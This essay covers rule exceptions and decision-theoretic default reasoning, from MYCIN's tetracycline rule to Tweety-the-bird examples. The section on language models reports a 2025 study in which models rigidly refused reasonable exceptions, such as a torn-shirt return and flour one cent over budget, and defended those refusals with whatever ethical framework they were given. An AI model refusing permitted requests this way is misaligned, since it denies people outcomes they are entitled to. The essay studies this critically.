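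The difference appears when the child has an infection that could be fatal. A doctor who knows that tetracycline won't kill the child can decide that the teeth matter less than treating the infection, and prescribe the drug. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) attributes this to the expert's ability to reason about why the rule exists. MYCIN lacked that ability. If a doctor typed "why" in response to a question, MYCIN could display the rule that needed the answer, but it couldn't explain the rule. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, acknowledges a related weakness. They had put all of the system's knowledge into rules and tables without separating causal links from rules of thumb.

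A child with a deadly infection is a different sort of exception from a penguin. A penguin makes "Tweety flies" false, but in the child's case everything up to step 4 is still true, including that the teeth will become discolored and that this is undesirable. Only the final step fails, because leaving the infection untreated would be worse, so learning more about tetracycline and teeth would never reveal the exception.

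Clancey has another example that is much closer to the penguin. People normally caught meningitis caused by the organism Coccidioides by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley, but it once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the organism there. Anyone who reasoned that a patient who had never been to the Valley couldn't have the disease would have reached a false conclusion about the world. A doctor who knew how the disease spreads could work out what had happened.

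Reasons also matter because an emergency can justify breaking one rule but make it more important to follow another of the same form. MYCIN had a rule that excluded five antibiotics, including erythromycin and vancomycin, for patients with meningitis. No reason was included in the rule, but presumably these drugs didn't reach the fluid around the brain well enough to work. If so, the rule becomes more important to follow as the threat to the patient's life grows, because an ineffective drug wastes time. The same threat is a reason to break the tetracycline rule. A program that has only the two prohibitions has no basis for choosing which one to reconsider in an emergency.

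Storing the reason along with the rule, as Clancey wanted, would therefore have helped, but the reason alone isn't enough to decide when to break the rule. Clancey's diagram of reasons for withholding drugs puts discolored teeth in the same category as nausea, diarrhea and sensitivity to light, all "undesirable body changes". This works well for teaching, because the category shows students why doctors avoid the drug. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it also needs to know how undesirable each change is, and permanently black teeth are much worse than an afternoon of nausea.

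### Calculating when to break the rule

In *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986) proposed using decision theory to judge individual rules, and tried this on a rule from MYCIN, which Shortliffe had helped design. They used an automated tool for the calculations and plots, and suggested that expert systems could use such analyses to justify their decisions.

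For the tetracycline rule, a simple version of such a calculation needs five numbers:

- m, the chance that the child dies if the infection isn't cured
- a, the chance that tetracycline cures it
- b, the chance that the best other drug cures it
- s, the chance that tetracycline discolors the teeth
- r, how bad discolored teeth are, as a fraction of how bad death is

Choosing tetracycline over the other drug reduces the risk of death by m(a − b), and it adds an expected harm of sr. Ignoring other side effects, the doctor should break the rule if

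m(a − b) > sr

Suppose s is 50% and r is 1/1,000, so the right side is 0.0005. The doctor should then prescribe tetracycline if it would prevent more than one death in 2,000 such cases. The table uses invented numbers for three children:

| Infection | m | b (other drug) | a (tetracycline) | Reduction in risk of death | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1% | 90% | 95% | 0.005 percentage points | Follow the rule |
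| Dangerous, with an equally good drug available | 50% | 90% | 90% | None | Follow the rule |
| Dangerous, with no equally good drug | 50% | 60% | 90% | 15 percentage points | Break the rule |

The middle row shows that danger alone doesn't justify breaking the rule. If an author added "unless the infection is life-threatening" to the rule, MYCIN might discolor this child's teeth unnecessarily. The exception depends on what other drugs are available, so the answer for the same child could change if the bacterium became resistant to one of them.

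The choice in the bottom row doesn't require an accurate value for r, because tetracycline is better unless discolored teeth are at least 30% as bad as death. Following the rule would lead to about 15 additional deaths among 100 children like the one in that row. Yet the rule looks cautious because it forbids something, and an author who wanted MYCIN to err on the side of safety would gladly have included it. Avoiding a risky act can be dangerous, as it is when the keeper holds on to Tweety in a burning building.

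### Costs hidden in the certainty factors

MYCIN took some account of how harmful an error could be. Clancey noticed that the certainty factors in its causal rules generally mixed probability with judgments about harms and benefits. They reflected both how strongly a symptom pointed to a cause and how important it was to consider that cause when choosing a treatment. A factor of 0.4 might therefore mean that an organism was fairly likely, or that it was unlikely but disastrous to miss.

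This is a sensible way to get good prescriptions from a program that has only one number for each conclusion. But the number suits only the purpose the doctor chose it for. A hospital that used MYCIN's certainty factors to estimate how common each organism was would overestimate the rare, dangerous ones. It couldn't correct the error, because nobody had recorded the two judgments separately. Jeffrey objected for the same reason to using a single verdict on a vaccine for both children and monkeys.

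It also helped that MYCIN looked for drugs that would cover all the likely organisms, so it could often choose a suitable drug even if it ranked the organisms incorrectly. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz call MYCIN a "forgiving application" in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*. They report that its conclusions changed little when researchers used coarser certainty factors, though MYCIN's builders warned against generalizing from this. In a simple comparison with probability theory, certainty factors responded to evidence half as strongly as they should have, and in 25% of cases they moved in the wrong direction.

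Henrion and a colleague, Cooley, also built two programs for treating diseased apple trees. The rule-based program recommended a fungicide whenever it suspected a fungal infection. The other program weighed the price of the fungicide against the chance of damage and the value of a healthy tree. In one case it calculated that the fungicide was barely worth using, which contradicted the expert whose knowledge it used. After going through the analysis, the expert had a new insight into the problem and changed his mind.

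The rule-based program was unlikely to lead to this discovery because its builders had adjusted it to agree with the expert as closely as possible. If an expert has misjudged a cost, a program built that way will repeat the mistake.

### Language models and stated policies

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can be given rules in ordinary English rather than depending on a fixed list written by an expert. Their training text also contains a great deal about why people have such rules. A model might therefore be better than MYCIN at recognizing when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

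*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In one scenario, a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, but the company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. Of the people who considered this case, 72.7% would have processed the return, mostly because the damage wasn't the customer's fault. The models usually refused. OpenAI's o1 reasoned that the return did not meet the policy because the shirt was not in its original condition.

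There were six scenarios with ten versions each, which differed in how badly an exception would violate the policy. The 303 human participants each saw one version of every scenario. Most of them were willing to make exceptions such as these:

| Stated limit | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A friend will pay at most $10 for flour | The flour, for a birthday cake, costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
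| Stop at red lights | Someone has fainted on the sidewalk ahead | 83.3% |
| Benefits only for families below an income threshold | A family earns $1 too much | 79.1% |
| Deliveries only within a certain radius | The address is 0.01 miles outside | 59.6% |

In many of the 60 versions, the models refused nearly every time. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55, and Google's Gemini models in 48. Only about 30 people saw each version, so a figure such as 72.7% could easily be off by eight percentage points, but that is far too small an error to explain why nearly all people buy the flour when almost none of the models do.

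People also became stricter as the violations got larger. At 15 miles outside the delivery radius, 90.6% of them refused. Most of the models were about as strict over a cent as over several dollars. In the shirt scenario, the Claude models' overall refusal rate fell and then rose again as the violations became more serious.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have since released newer ones, so the percentages are evidence only about that generation. DiSorbo and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar problem. Language models had to predict when people would allow someone to break a rule. They did little better than chance and often gave the same prediction for every case.

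### Where the resemblance to MYCIN ends

The torn shirt closely parallels the tetracycline rule. A shop presumably requires returns to be in their original condition so that customers can't wear a shirt, damage it and then get their money back. That reason doesn't apply to a shirt that arrived torn. The policy given to the model doesn't state its purpose, just as MYCIN's rule didn't mention teeth. People supplied the purpose themselves, while the models mostly followed the wording.

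But MYCIN had no information about teeth, whereas the models could discuss consequences at length. DiSorbo and colleagues asked several of them to reason within an ethical framework, including consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, but this barely reduced the refusals. Told to reason as a consequentialist, OpenAI's GPT-4o still declined to buy the flour for $10.01, saying that exceeding the budget might upset the friend, and didn't mention that the friend needed the flour for a birthday cake.

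In terms of the threshold L/(L + g), GPT-4o described the loss from buying the flour but left out the gain. The loss is a cent and the gain is a cake, so the threshold is close to zero, and even a small chance that the friend would approve justifies buying it. When DiSorbo and colleagues asked for virtue ethics instead, GPT-4o gave the same answer and cited integrity and trustworthiness. The models tended to defend following the policy with whichever framework they were given. So it isn't enough for a program to describe losses if the description only supports a decision that the rule has already settled.

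Some refusals may be justified. An official who pays benefits to a family above the legal threshold may be breaking the law, and about a fifth of the human participants wouldn't do it. A shop assistant may suspect that the customer tore the shirt, though the scenario states that it arrived torn. The participants and models also had to either grant or refuse the exception. In real life, the obvious thing to do about the flour is to phone the friend, and GPT-4o did suggest telling the friend about the price.

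The experiment also doesn't show how the models respond to the harm an error would do. The ten versions of a scenario vary how far the case is from the limit, but not how much harm a refusal would do. For example, the price of the flour goes up while the cake stays equally important. The models were most flexible about the red light, which involves a medical emergency, and the shirts, which involve a refund, so there is no obvious pattern. A more informative test would keep the price one cent over the limit and vary what the flour is for.

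MYCIN and a language model that acts as a customer service agent also differ in whether a person checks their output. McCarthy could count on a physician to notice that a cholera patient needs fluids. Nobody checks the decisions of an agent that processes returns by itself, so the customer with the torn shirt doesn't get a refund.

The models were much easier to correct, however. Asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly, but further training on human answers to the scenarios helped a lot, especially when the answers came with explanations. After training on 50 explained examples, OpenAI's models made decisions closer to people's, even in scenarios unrelated to the one in the examples. This fits Clancey's view of why experts can break rules. An explanation such as "It wasn't the customer's fault" applies to a late parcel as well as to a torn shirt, while a bare "yes" to one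 return doesn't show what to do about the next problem. Attaching an explanation to a MYCIN rule would have changed what a student could learn from the program, but not what it prescribed.

However, the model is trained to agree with people, which the rule-based program for apple trees was also meant to do. If most people misjudge how much harm an exception would cause, a model trained on their explanations will learn to make the same mistake and give the same reasons for it.

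## Proposals to bring the cost of error into default reasoning

Langlotz and colleagues used decision theory to evaluate an existing MYCIN rule. Other researchers tried to build the cost of error into the meaning of a default or into how a program uses it. Their proposals require very different amounts of information about probabilities and harms. The proposals that require the least tend to produce the worst advice for the keeper on the roof.

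### Adopting a rule because it is useful

Doyle proposed in 1988 that we should adopt a default if holding it has a higher expected utility than not holding it. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Doyle's example is a driver who packs the car every morning without checking that it works. Let b be the benefit if the car starts, c the effort of packing and starting it, C the much greater effort of inspecting the engine, and p the chance that the car works:

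| | Car works | Car doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it works | b − c | −c − C |
| Check first | b − C | −C |

On average, assuming is better than checking by

[p(b − c) + (1 − p)(−c − C)] − [p(b − C) + (1 − p)(−C)] = pC − c

so the driver should assume that the car works if pC > c. If packing takes one minute and an inspection takes 30, this holds whenever p is above 1/30. The assumption is worth making even for a car that starts only one morning in ten, because a mistake wastes just the minute spent packing.

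On the roof, a mistake does much more harm. Suppose again that Tweety has a 95% chance of being able to fly. Suppose also that a successful release is worth g, that losing Tweety does 100g of harm, and that checking takes effort worth 0.1g. Assuming that Tweety can fly saves 0.1g but loses 5g on average, so by Doyle's test the keeper shouldn't assume it.

One can do this calculation for each question as it comes up, or in advance for a whole rule. Doyle observed that in most AI systems the designer decides in advance which guesses are good and writes them into the rules. This can miss a case where the guess is dangerous. Suppose a program must answer 1,000 questions about whether some bird flies, and assuming "yes" saves a $1 check each time. In 999 of these cases a mistake costs nothing. In the other, someone will release a $500 bird from a roof if the answer is yes. The default saves $1,000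 in checks and loses an average of $25 (5% of $500), so it is well worth adopting. But the program will then assume that the bird on the roof can fly, when it should have paid $1 to check.

Sometimes it is useful to assume something that is probably false. Doyle considers a visitor to an army base who needs directions and can't read the insignia of rank. The visitor should address the soldier as a colonel. Most soldiers aren't colonels, but the likely result of the mistake is that the soldier corrects it, feels flattered and is more eager to help, so the assumption's low probability is no objection to making it. The assumption is only good for asking directions. A visitor who also used it to count the colonels on the base would count far too many.

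Doyle used this example against researchers who justified a default by requiring its probability to exceed some threshold. Such a threshold concerns how likely a belief is to be true, but a decision depends on the consequences of holding it. "Tweety either flies or doesn't" is certain to be true, but a program that spent its time deriving such sentences would be useless. Looking only at utilities is just as bad because it leads to wishful thinking, as when a keeper assumes that Tweety can fly because a successful release would be wonderful.

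Doyle credits Yoav Shoham with a similar view of why we adopt defaults. Shoham (1987), in *Nonmonotonic Logics*, proposed a simple framework that covers the earlier logics. As Doyle describes it, an author ranks models by preference, and a program concludes whatever is true in all the most preferred ones. Circumscription is the case where models with fewer abnormal things rank higher. The ranking could also reflect how bad each error would be. An author could rank models in which Tweety can't fly above those in which Tweety can, so that a program used on the roof makes the cautious assumption. But the author would have to know about the roof, and would need the opposite ranking for the cage shop.

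### Conflicting defaults and voting

Like Chan with the sick eagle, Doyle made the choice between sceptical and credulous reasoning depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In Doyle's example, a doctor knows that a patient has one of several diseases, and the treatment for each harms people with the others. If the patient would probably recover anyway and the side effects are severe, the doctor should hold off, as a sceptical program would. If the side effects are mild, the doctor can reasonably guess, as a credulous program would. And if the patient is likely to die without treatment, the doctor has to guess even if the side effects are severe. The rules conflict in the same way in all three cases, so their logical form can't determine which policy is best.

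Doyle also had a more general reason to doubt that any one policy could be right. A default expresses a preference for some sets of beliefs over others, so combining conflicting defaults resembles combining the preferences of several people. This is a hard problem even with three people. Suppose three vets rank the options for an injured bird:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
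| Vet A | Release | Cage | Surgery |
| Vet B | Cage | Surgery | Release |
| Vet C | Surgery | Release | Cage |

Two of the three prefer release to the cage, two prefer the cage to surgery, and two prefer surgery to release. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't a peculiarity of majority voting. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, no method of combining their rankings satisfies all of these conditions:

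- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.
- The group's choice between two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third.

Doyle inferred that there is probably no universal theory of defaults either, only special theories that work well in some circumstances and badly in others. The argument is suggestive, but Doyle acknowledged that it isn't a proof. The preferences that simple defaults express may be too simple for Arrow's theorem to apply, and conditions that are fair to people may be unnecessary for beliefs. It is acceptable for a program to restore consistency by deleting a belief, but the equivalent in a group of people would be exiling whoever disagrees. Letting the penguin rule always override the bird rule also seems acceptable, even though it gives one rule more power than the other.

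### Treating a conclusion as a bet

Kadie (1988), in *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, kept the usual form of a default conclusion but changed its meaning. A program that concludes S from evidence e is judging that S is worth betting on:

P(S | e) > b

where b is the break-even probability, the same threshold L/(L + g) as before. In Kadie's example, a revolver has one bullet in six chambers and someone has spun the cylinder. A program can bet that the gun won't fire, which has a probability of 83%. If it stands to win or lose $1, b is 50% and it should take the bet. If it would win $1 or lose its life, it should refuse. Most nonmonotonic systems, according to Kadie, would take both bets, because the gun is equally unlikely to fire in each.

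Kadie's numbers for Tweety amount to a population of 110 birds, of which 90 fly, ten are penguins, and ten can't fly for other reasons. The probability that a bird flies is then 82%. For a bet that wins $1 if Tweety flies and loses $1.50 otherwise, b is 60%, so the program concludes that Tweety flies. If it learns that Tweety is a penguin, the probability falls to zero and it withdraws the conclusion. On the roof, where b is 99%, it does not conclude that Tweety flies.

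The program can also accept opposite conclusions for different purposes. With an 18% chance that Tweety can't fly, it may be worth both stretching a net below the roof in case Tweety can't fly and putting a top on the cage in case Tweety can. The two bets don't contradict each other, because neither asserts outright that Tweety can or can't fly.

The drawback is that Kadie's program can't use one conclusion as a premise for another, since two conclusions that are each a good bet may be a bad bet together, as with predictions that particular lottery tickets will lose. Instead, it has to calculate the probability of each new statement from the evidence.

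Infinite stakes are another difficulty. Kadie treats death as an infinite loss, so b is 100% and only certainty is enough. That is sensible for Russian roulette, but it would also forbid crossing a quiet street to pick up a dollar. Infinite gains cause the opposite problem. In Pascal's wager, which Doyle cites as a famous case of choosing a belief for its utility, an eternal reward makes it better to believe in God however small the chance that he exists.

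### Defaults that recommend acts

Poole (1992), in *Decision-Theoretic Defaults*, had defaults recommend what to do instead of what to believe. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, reports that Poole takes the utility of an act A, given evidence e, to be

U(A | e) = Σ u(w, A) · P(w | e)

where the sum is over all possible situations w, and u(w, A) is the value of doing A in situation w. For the keeper whose only evidence is that Tweety is a bird, releasing Tweety has a utility of −4.05g and not releasing Tweety has a utility of zero, so the default is to hold on. Suppose the keeper then learns that Tweety flew around the aviary this morning, which raises the chance that Tweety can fly to 99.9%. The utility of release is now 0.999g − 0.1g = 0.899g, and the recommendation changes. The reasoning is still nonmonotonic, but what the keeper withdraws is a piece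 of advice.

Pearl objected that this method needs a separate value for every combination of situation and act. Taken literally, it also fails when an act changes the evidence. In "if the light is on, turn it off", the evidence limits the sum to situations in which the light is on, even though the act is meant to turn it off. Avoiding this requires distinguishing the situation before the act from the situation after it.

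### Ignoring what wouldn't change the decision

In *On Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Defaults*, Brafman and Friedman (1995) argue that the purpose of defaults is to let us make fast, nearly optimal decisions by ignoring some possible states of the world. They use probability and utility to measure how much each state affects the decision, and accept a default if the states it ignores have little impact.

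To see how this works for Tweety, suppose we measure the impact of a state by how much we would lose on average if we decided as though it were impossible. "Birds fly" ignores the state in which Tweety can't fly:

| Decision | Best act, considering both states | Best act, ignoring "Tweety can't fly" | Average loss from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answer | Answer "flies" | Answer "flies" | None |
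| Top for the cage | Add the top | Add the top | None |
| Release from a roof | Hold on to Tweety | Release Tweety | 4.05g |

The default is therefore acceptable in the quiz and the cage shop but not on the roof. A very likely state can still have no impact, as when most of the birds in the cage shop are penguins, while a one-in-a-million chance matters if the loss is large enough.

Brafman and Friedman also proved that any set of default conclusions that fits this account must satisfy the properties of cumulative reasoning. One such property is that a reasoner who learns something it already expected keeps its other conclusions. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor had judged logics by these properties, and encouragingly, the properties also follow from a theory of what defaults are for. Brafman and Friedman argue that their defaults and Poole's can work together. Presumably a program would use Brafman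 and Friedman's defaults to reduce the number of situations it considers and Poole's to choose an act.

### Orders of magnitude

All these methods need numbers, and people who write default rules often don't have them. Pearl wanted to use orders of magnitude instead. Let ε be a small number, say 1/10. A situation has a degree of surprise κ if its probability is about ε to the power κ, so a chance of roughly one in ten has κ = 1. An outcome has a utility rank of +i or −i if the gain or loss is about 1/εⁱ, so if g is the unit, losing 100g has rank −2.

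A loss of rank −i with surprise κ contributes a loss of about i − κ orders of magnitude to the average. For each act, let n⁻ be the largest such contribution from bad outcomes and n⁺ the largest from good ones, counting anything below zero as zero. The act's rating is

n⁺ − n⁻, or "ambiguous" if n⁺ = n⁻ > 0

You ought to do something, according to Pearl, if doing it has a higher rating than not doing it. With a 5% chance that Tweety can't fly, which we can round to κ = 1, the results are as follows:

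| Act | Rank of the gain | Rank of the loss | n⁺ | n⁻ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "flies" in a quiz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Releasing Tweety from the roof | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The same, if success is worth ten times as much | +1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Ambiguous |

Holding on to Tweety has a rating of zero, so in the middle row the keeper should hold on. The keeper can reach this conclusion without knowing whether the loss was 80g or 150g.

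The quiz contestant gets no advice, because Pearl's "ought" applies only to large differences. The bottom row is a bigger problem. The average result of release is 9.5g − 5g = +4.5g with p at 95%, but 8.5g − 15g = −6.5g with p at 85%. The keeper should therefore release Tweety at 95% but not at 85%, yet the method treats the two cases alike because 5% and 15% both round to one in ten. Pearl suggests treating an ambiguous act as a bad one, as a cautious person would, but allows for other attitudes.

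Pearl also saw that a program must distinguish finding something true from making it true. Finding the ground wet suggests rain, but wetting it with a hose doesn't. Likewise, nearly every bird we see in midair can fly. A program that used this fact to predict whether Tweety would fly if released would recommend the release, even though Tweety would be in midair only because the keeper let go. Pearl therefore uses a diagram of causes and effects alongside the rankings of surprise and utility.

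### Separate rankings of normality and preference

In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, Boutilier (1994) ranks possible situations by how normal they are and, separately, by how desirable they are, without measuring either, even roughly. The default A ⇒ B means that B is true in the most normal situations where A is true. The statement I(B | A), or "ideally B, given A", means that B is true in the most preferred situations where A is true. Preferences can therefore have exceptions, as defaults do. For example, someone can prefer coffee, but prefer tea if the coffee urn is empty.

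In the simplest case, a program decides what to do in two steps:

1. It uses the defaults to conclude what is true of the things it can't control.
2. It finds the most preferred situations in which those conclusions are true, and acts to bring one of them about.

If it is cloudy, and clouds usually mean rain, the program concludes that it will rain and takes an umbrella. This is sensible, although the best outcome on a cloudy day is for it to stay dry and for the program not to have taken an umbrella.

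Boutilier points out that the same procedure can be lethal. Suppose that people who run across a freeway normally reach the other side, and that running saves five minutes compared with using the crosswalk. The program concludes that it will get across safely. It then ranks only the situations in which it does, putting those with earlier arrivals first, so it runs. On the roof, it concludes by default that Tweety flies and then releases Tweety. The program ranks losing the bird last, but the default rules out that outcome before the program consults the ranking.

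Boutilier worked out how bad such decisions can be. Suppose the default conclusions are true with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the chance of error. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, and δ the smallest difference between any two levels. Then acting on the defaults is worse than the best choice by at most εΔ, and it is certain to be at least as good as any alternative if

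(1 − ε)δ ≥ εΔ

In the quiz, the outcomes are worth 1, 0 and −1, so δ is 1 and Δ is 2. With ε at 5%, the left side is 0.95 and the right side is 0.1, so the contestant can rely on the default. On the roof, the outcomes are worth g, 0 and −100g. The left side is 0.95g and the right side is 5.05g, so the guarantee doesn't apply. For it to apply, ε would have to be at most 1/102, which means at least a 99.02% chance that Tweety flies. This is almost exactly the threshold that L/(L + g) gives. To run this test, however, the keeper needs numbers that the two rankings leave out.

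If the defaults don't settle some important fact, Boutilier's program can follow either of two strategies. The cautious one is the minimax rule, which compares only the worst results, and the optimistic one compares only the best results. Without any default about flying, they would give these answers:

| Decision | Cautious | Optimistic | Weighing gains and losses, with p at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
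| Roof | Hold on to Tweety | Release Tweety | Hold on to Tweety |
| Cage | Add the top | Leave off the top | Add the top |
| Quiz | Don't answer | Answer | Answer |

The cautious strategy works well where mistakes have serious consequences, but it would keep the contestant from answering even if 999 birds in 1,000 flew. And it protects Tweety only if the program has no default about birds. Once "birds fly" is in the database, the worst outcome of a release in the program's reasoning is that Tweety flies away safely, so even a cautious program releases Tweety.

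The logic can also pick out the observations that could change the choice. For a cautious keeper, only good news can do that, because the keeper already acts as if the worst case were true. Sometimes two observations may be useful only together. If Tweety needs both a healed wing and a full set of feathers to fly, a keeper who confirms just one of them will still hold on. But the rankings don't measure how much an observation is worth, so the keeper can't weigh it against the trouble of climbing down for binoculars.

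### What rankings alone cannot decide

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, examined the most natural way to combine a ranking by preference with a ranking by likelihood, which is to prefer one act to another if it is more likely to turn out better than to turn out worse. Releasing Tweety turns out better than holding on if Tweety flies and worse if not. Flying is more likely, so this rule recommends release, however valuable the bird is.

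The rule can also produce circular preferences, as the vets did. If three equally likely diagnoses replace the three vets, each with its own ranking of release, cage and surgery, then each option is more likely than not to turn out better than one of the others, and no option is best. Dubois and colleagues give an example with six states and three acts, in which each act beats the next with a probability of 5/9.

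They avoided the circles by considering only the most plausible states in which two acts have different results. This requires a form of uncertainty closely related to the nonmonotonic inference that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor described, so it seems well suited to default reasoning. But the method turned out to be either very risky or very indecisive. If it is more plausible that Tweety flies than that he doesn't, then under this method the keeper should let go, even if losing the bird is a million times worse than the release is good. If flying and not flying are equally plausible, the method gives no preference between the cage builder's options, although one risks $5 and the other $500.

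Later work suggests that a cleverer rule wouldn't help much. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, required that a choice between two acts depend only on which one does better in each state, and showed that this leaves only one possible form of rule. In Tweety's case, the threshold L/(L + g) depends on the ratio of the loss to the gain, but a ranking shows only that losing Tweety is worse than keeping Tweety.

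*Arguing for Decisions* describes another qualitative model, which puts important goals ahead of minor ones unless success is unlikely, and ignores unlikely possibilities. The paper acknowledges that ignoring them isn't always reasonable, but considers it appropriate for simple, everyday decisions. That seems right, but the model would need some way to exclude decisions such as whether to release a bird from a roof.

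### Why keep defaults at all

If the keeper needs probabilities and utilities anyway, the default may seem pointless, because a program that has them can calculate the best act directly without concluding that Tweety flies. Kadie took roughly this view, while noting Pearl's objection that in daily life considering the payoffs takes more effort than it is worth. Kadie's reply, that computation takes no effort in an idealized system, is true but doesn't help anyone who has to build a real one.

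The numbers are hard to obtain because each additional uncertain fact doubles the number of situations to consider. Twenty such facts give 1,048,576 situations. Boutilier points out that measuring a person's preferences takes at least as many questions as there are situations. At one question per second, that would take about 12 days without a break, and a zoo involves far more than 20 facts.

In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui suggested using defaults to supply the utilities. By default, the value of a situation is the sum of the values of its features, so an author has to list only the exceptions. If smoking counts for −20 and cancer for −50, the program uses −70 for both together unless someone has recorded −60 for the combination.

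The program then treats each calculation as an argument that a more complete calculation can defeat. In Loui's example, someone is deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car, which is worth 2 points. There is a 40% chance that the department will pay. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving, the Alfa is worth 10 points if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. Its average is 3.4, so it is the better choice. When the renter also considers how the department chairman will react, the Alfa's values drop to 8 and −4. Its average falls to 0.8, which makes the economy car the better choice.

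Loui's program can act whenever its time runs out, on the best argument it has found so far. This is realistic, but it makes the program's recommendation depend on the order in which it finds arguments. If the first argument about Tweety covers only the benefits of a release, and the keeper has to decide before the program finds a second one, the program will recommend releasing the bird.

Brafman and Friedman's proposal seems to have a similar problem, since a program would have to examine a state to find out whether it can ignore that state. Someone can do this work in advance for many later decisions, which is a good reason to have defaults. But the work covers only the decisions that this person foresaw, so testing a default thoroughly in the cage shop doesn't show that it works on the roof.

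However, a program may not need the full calculation to recognise when a default is too risky to act on. A default that is right 95% of the time is worth acting on only if the loss from an error is less than 19 times the gain from being right. A keeper who estimates the loss at 100 times the gain would therefore be right to hold on to Tweety even if that estimate were five times too high. Rough figures are enough when the loss is this much larger than the gain, and Pearl's orders of magnitude can represent them. The program would still need some idea of how often the default fails, which the rule "birds fly" doesn't include.
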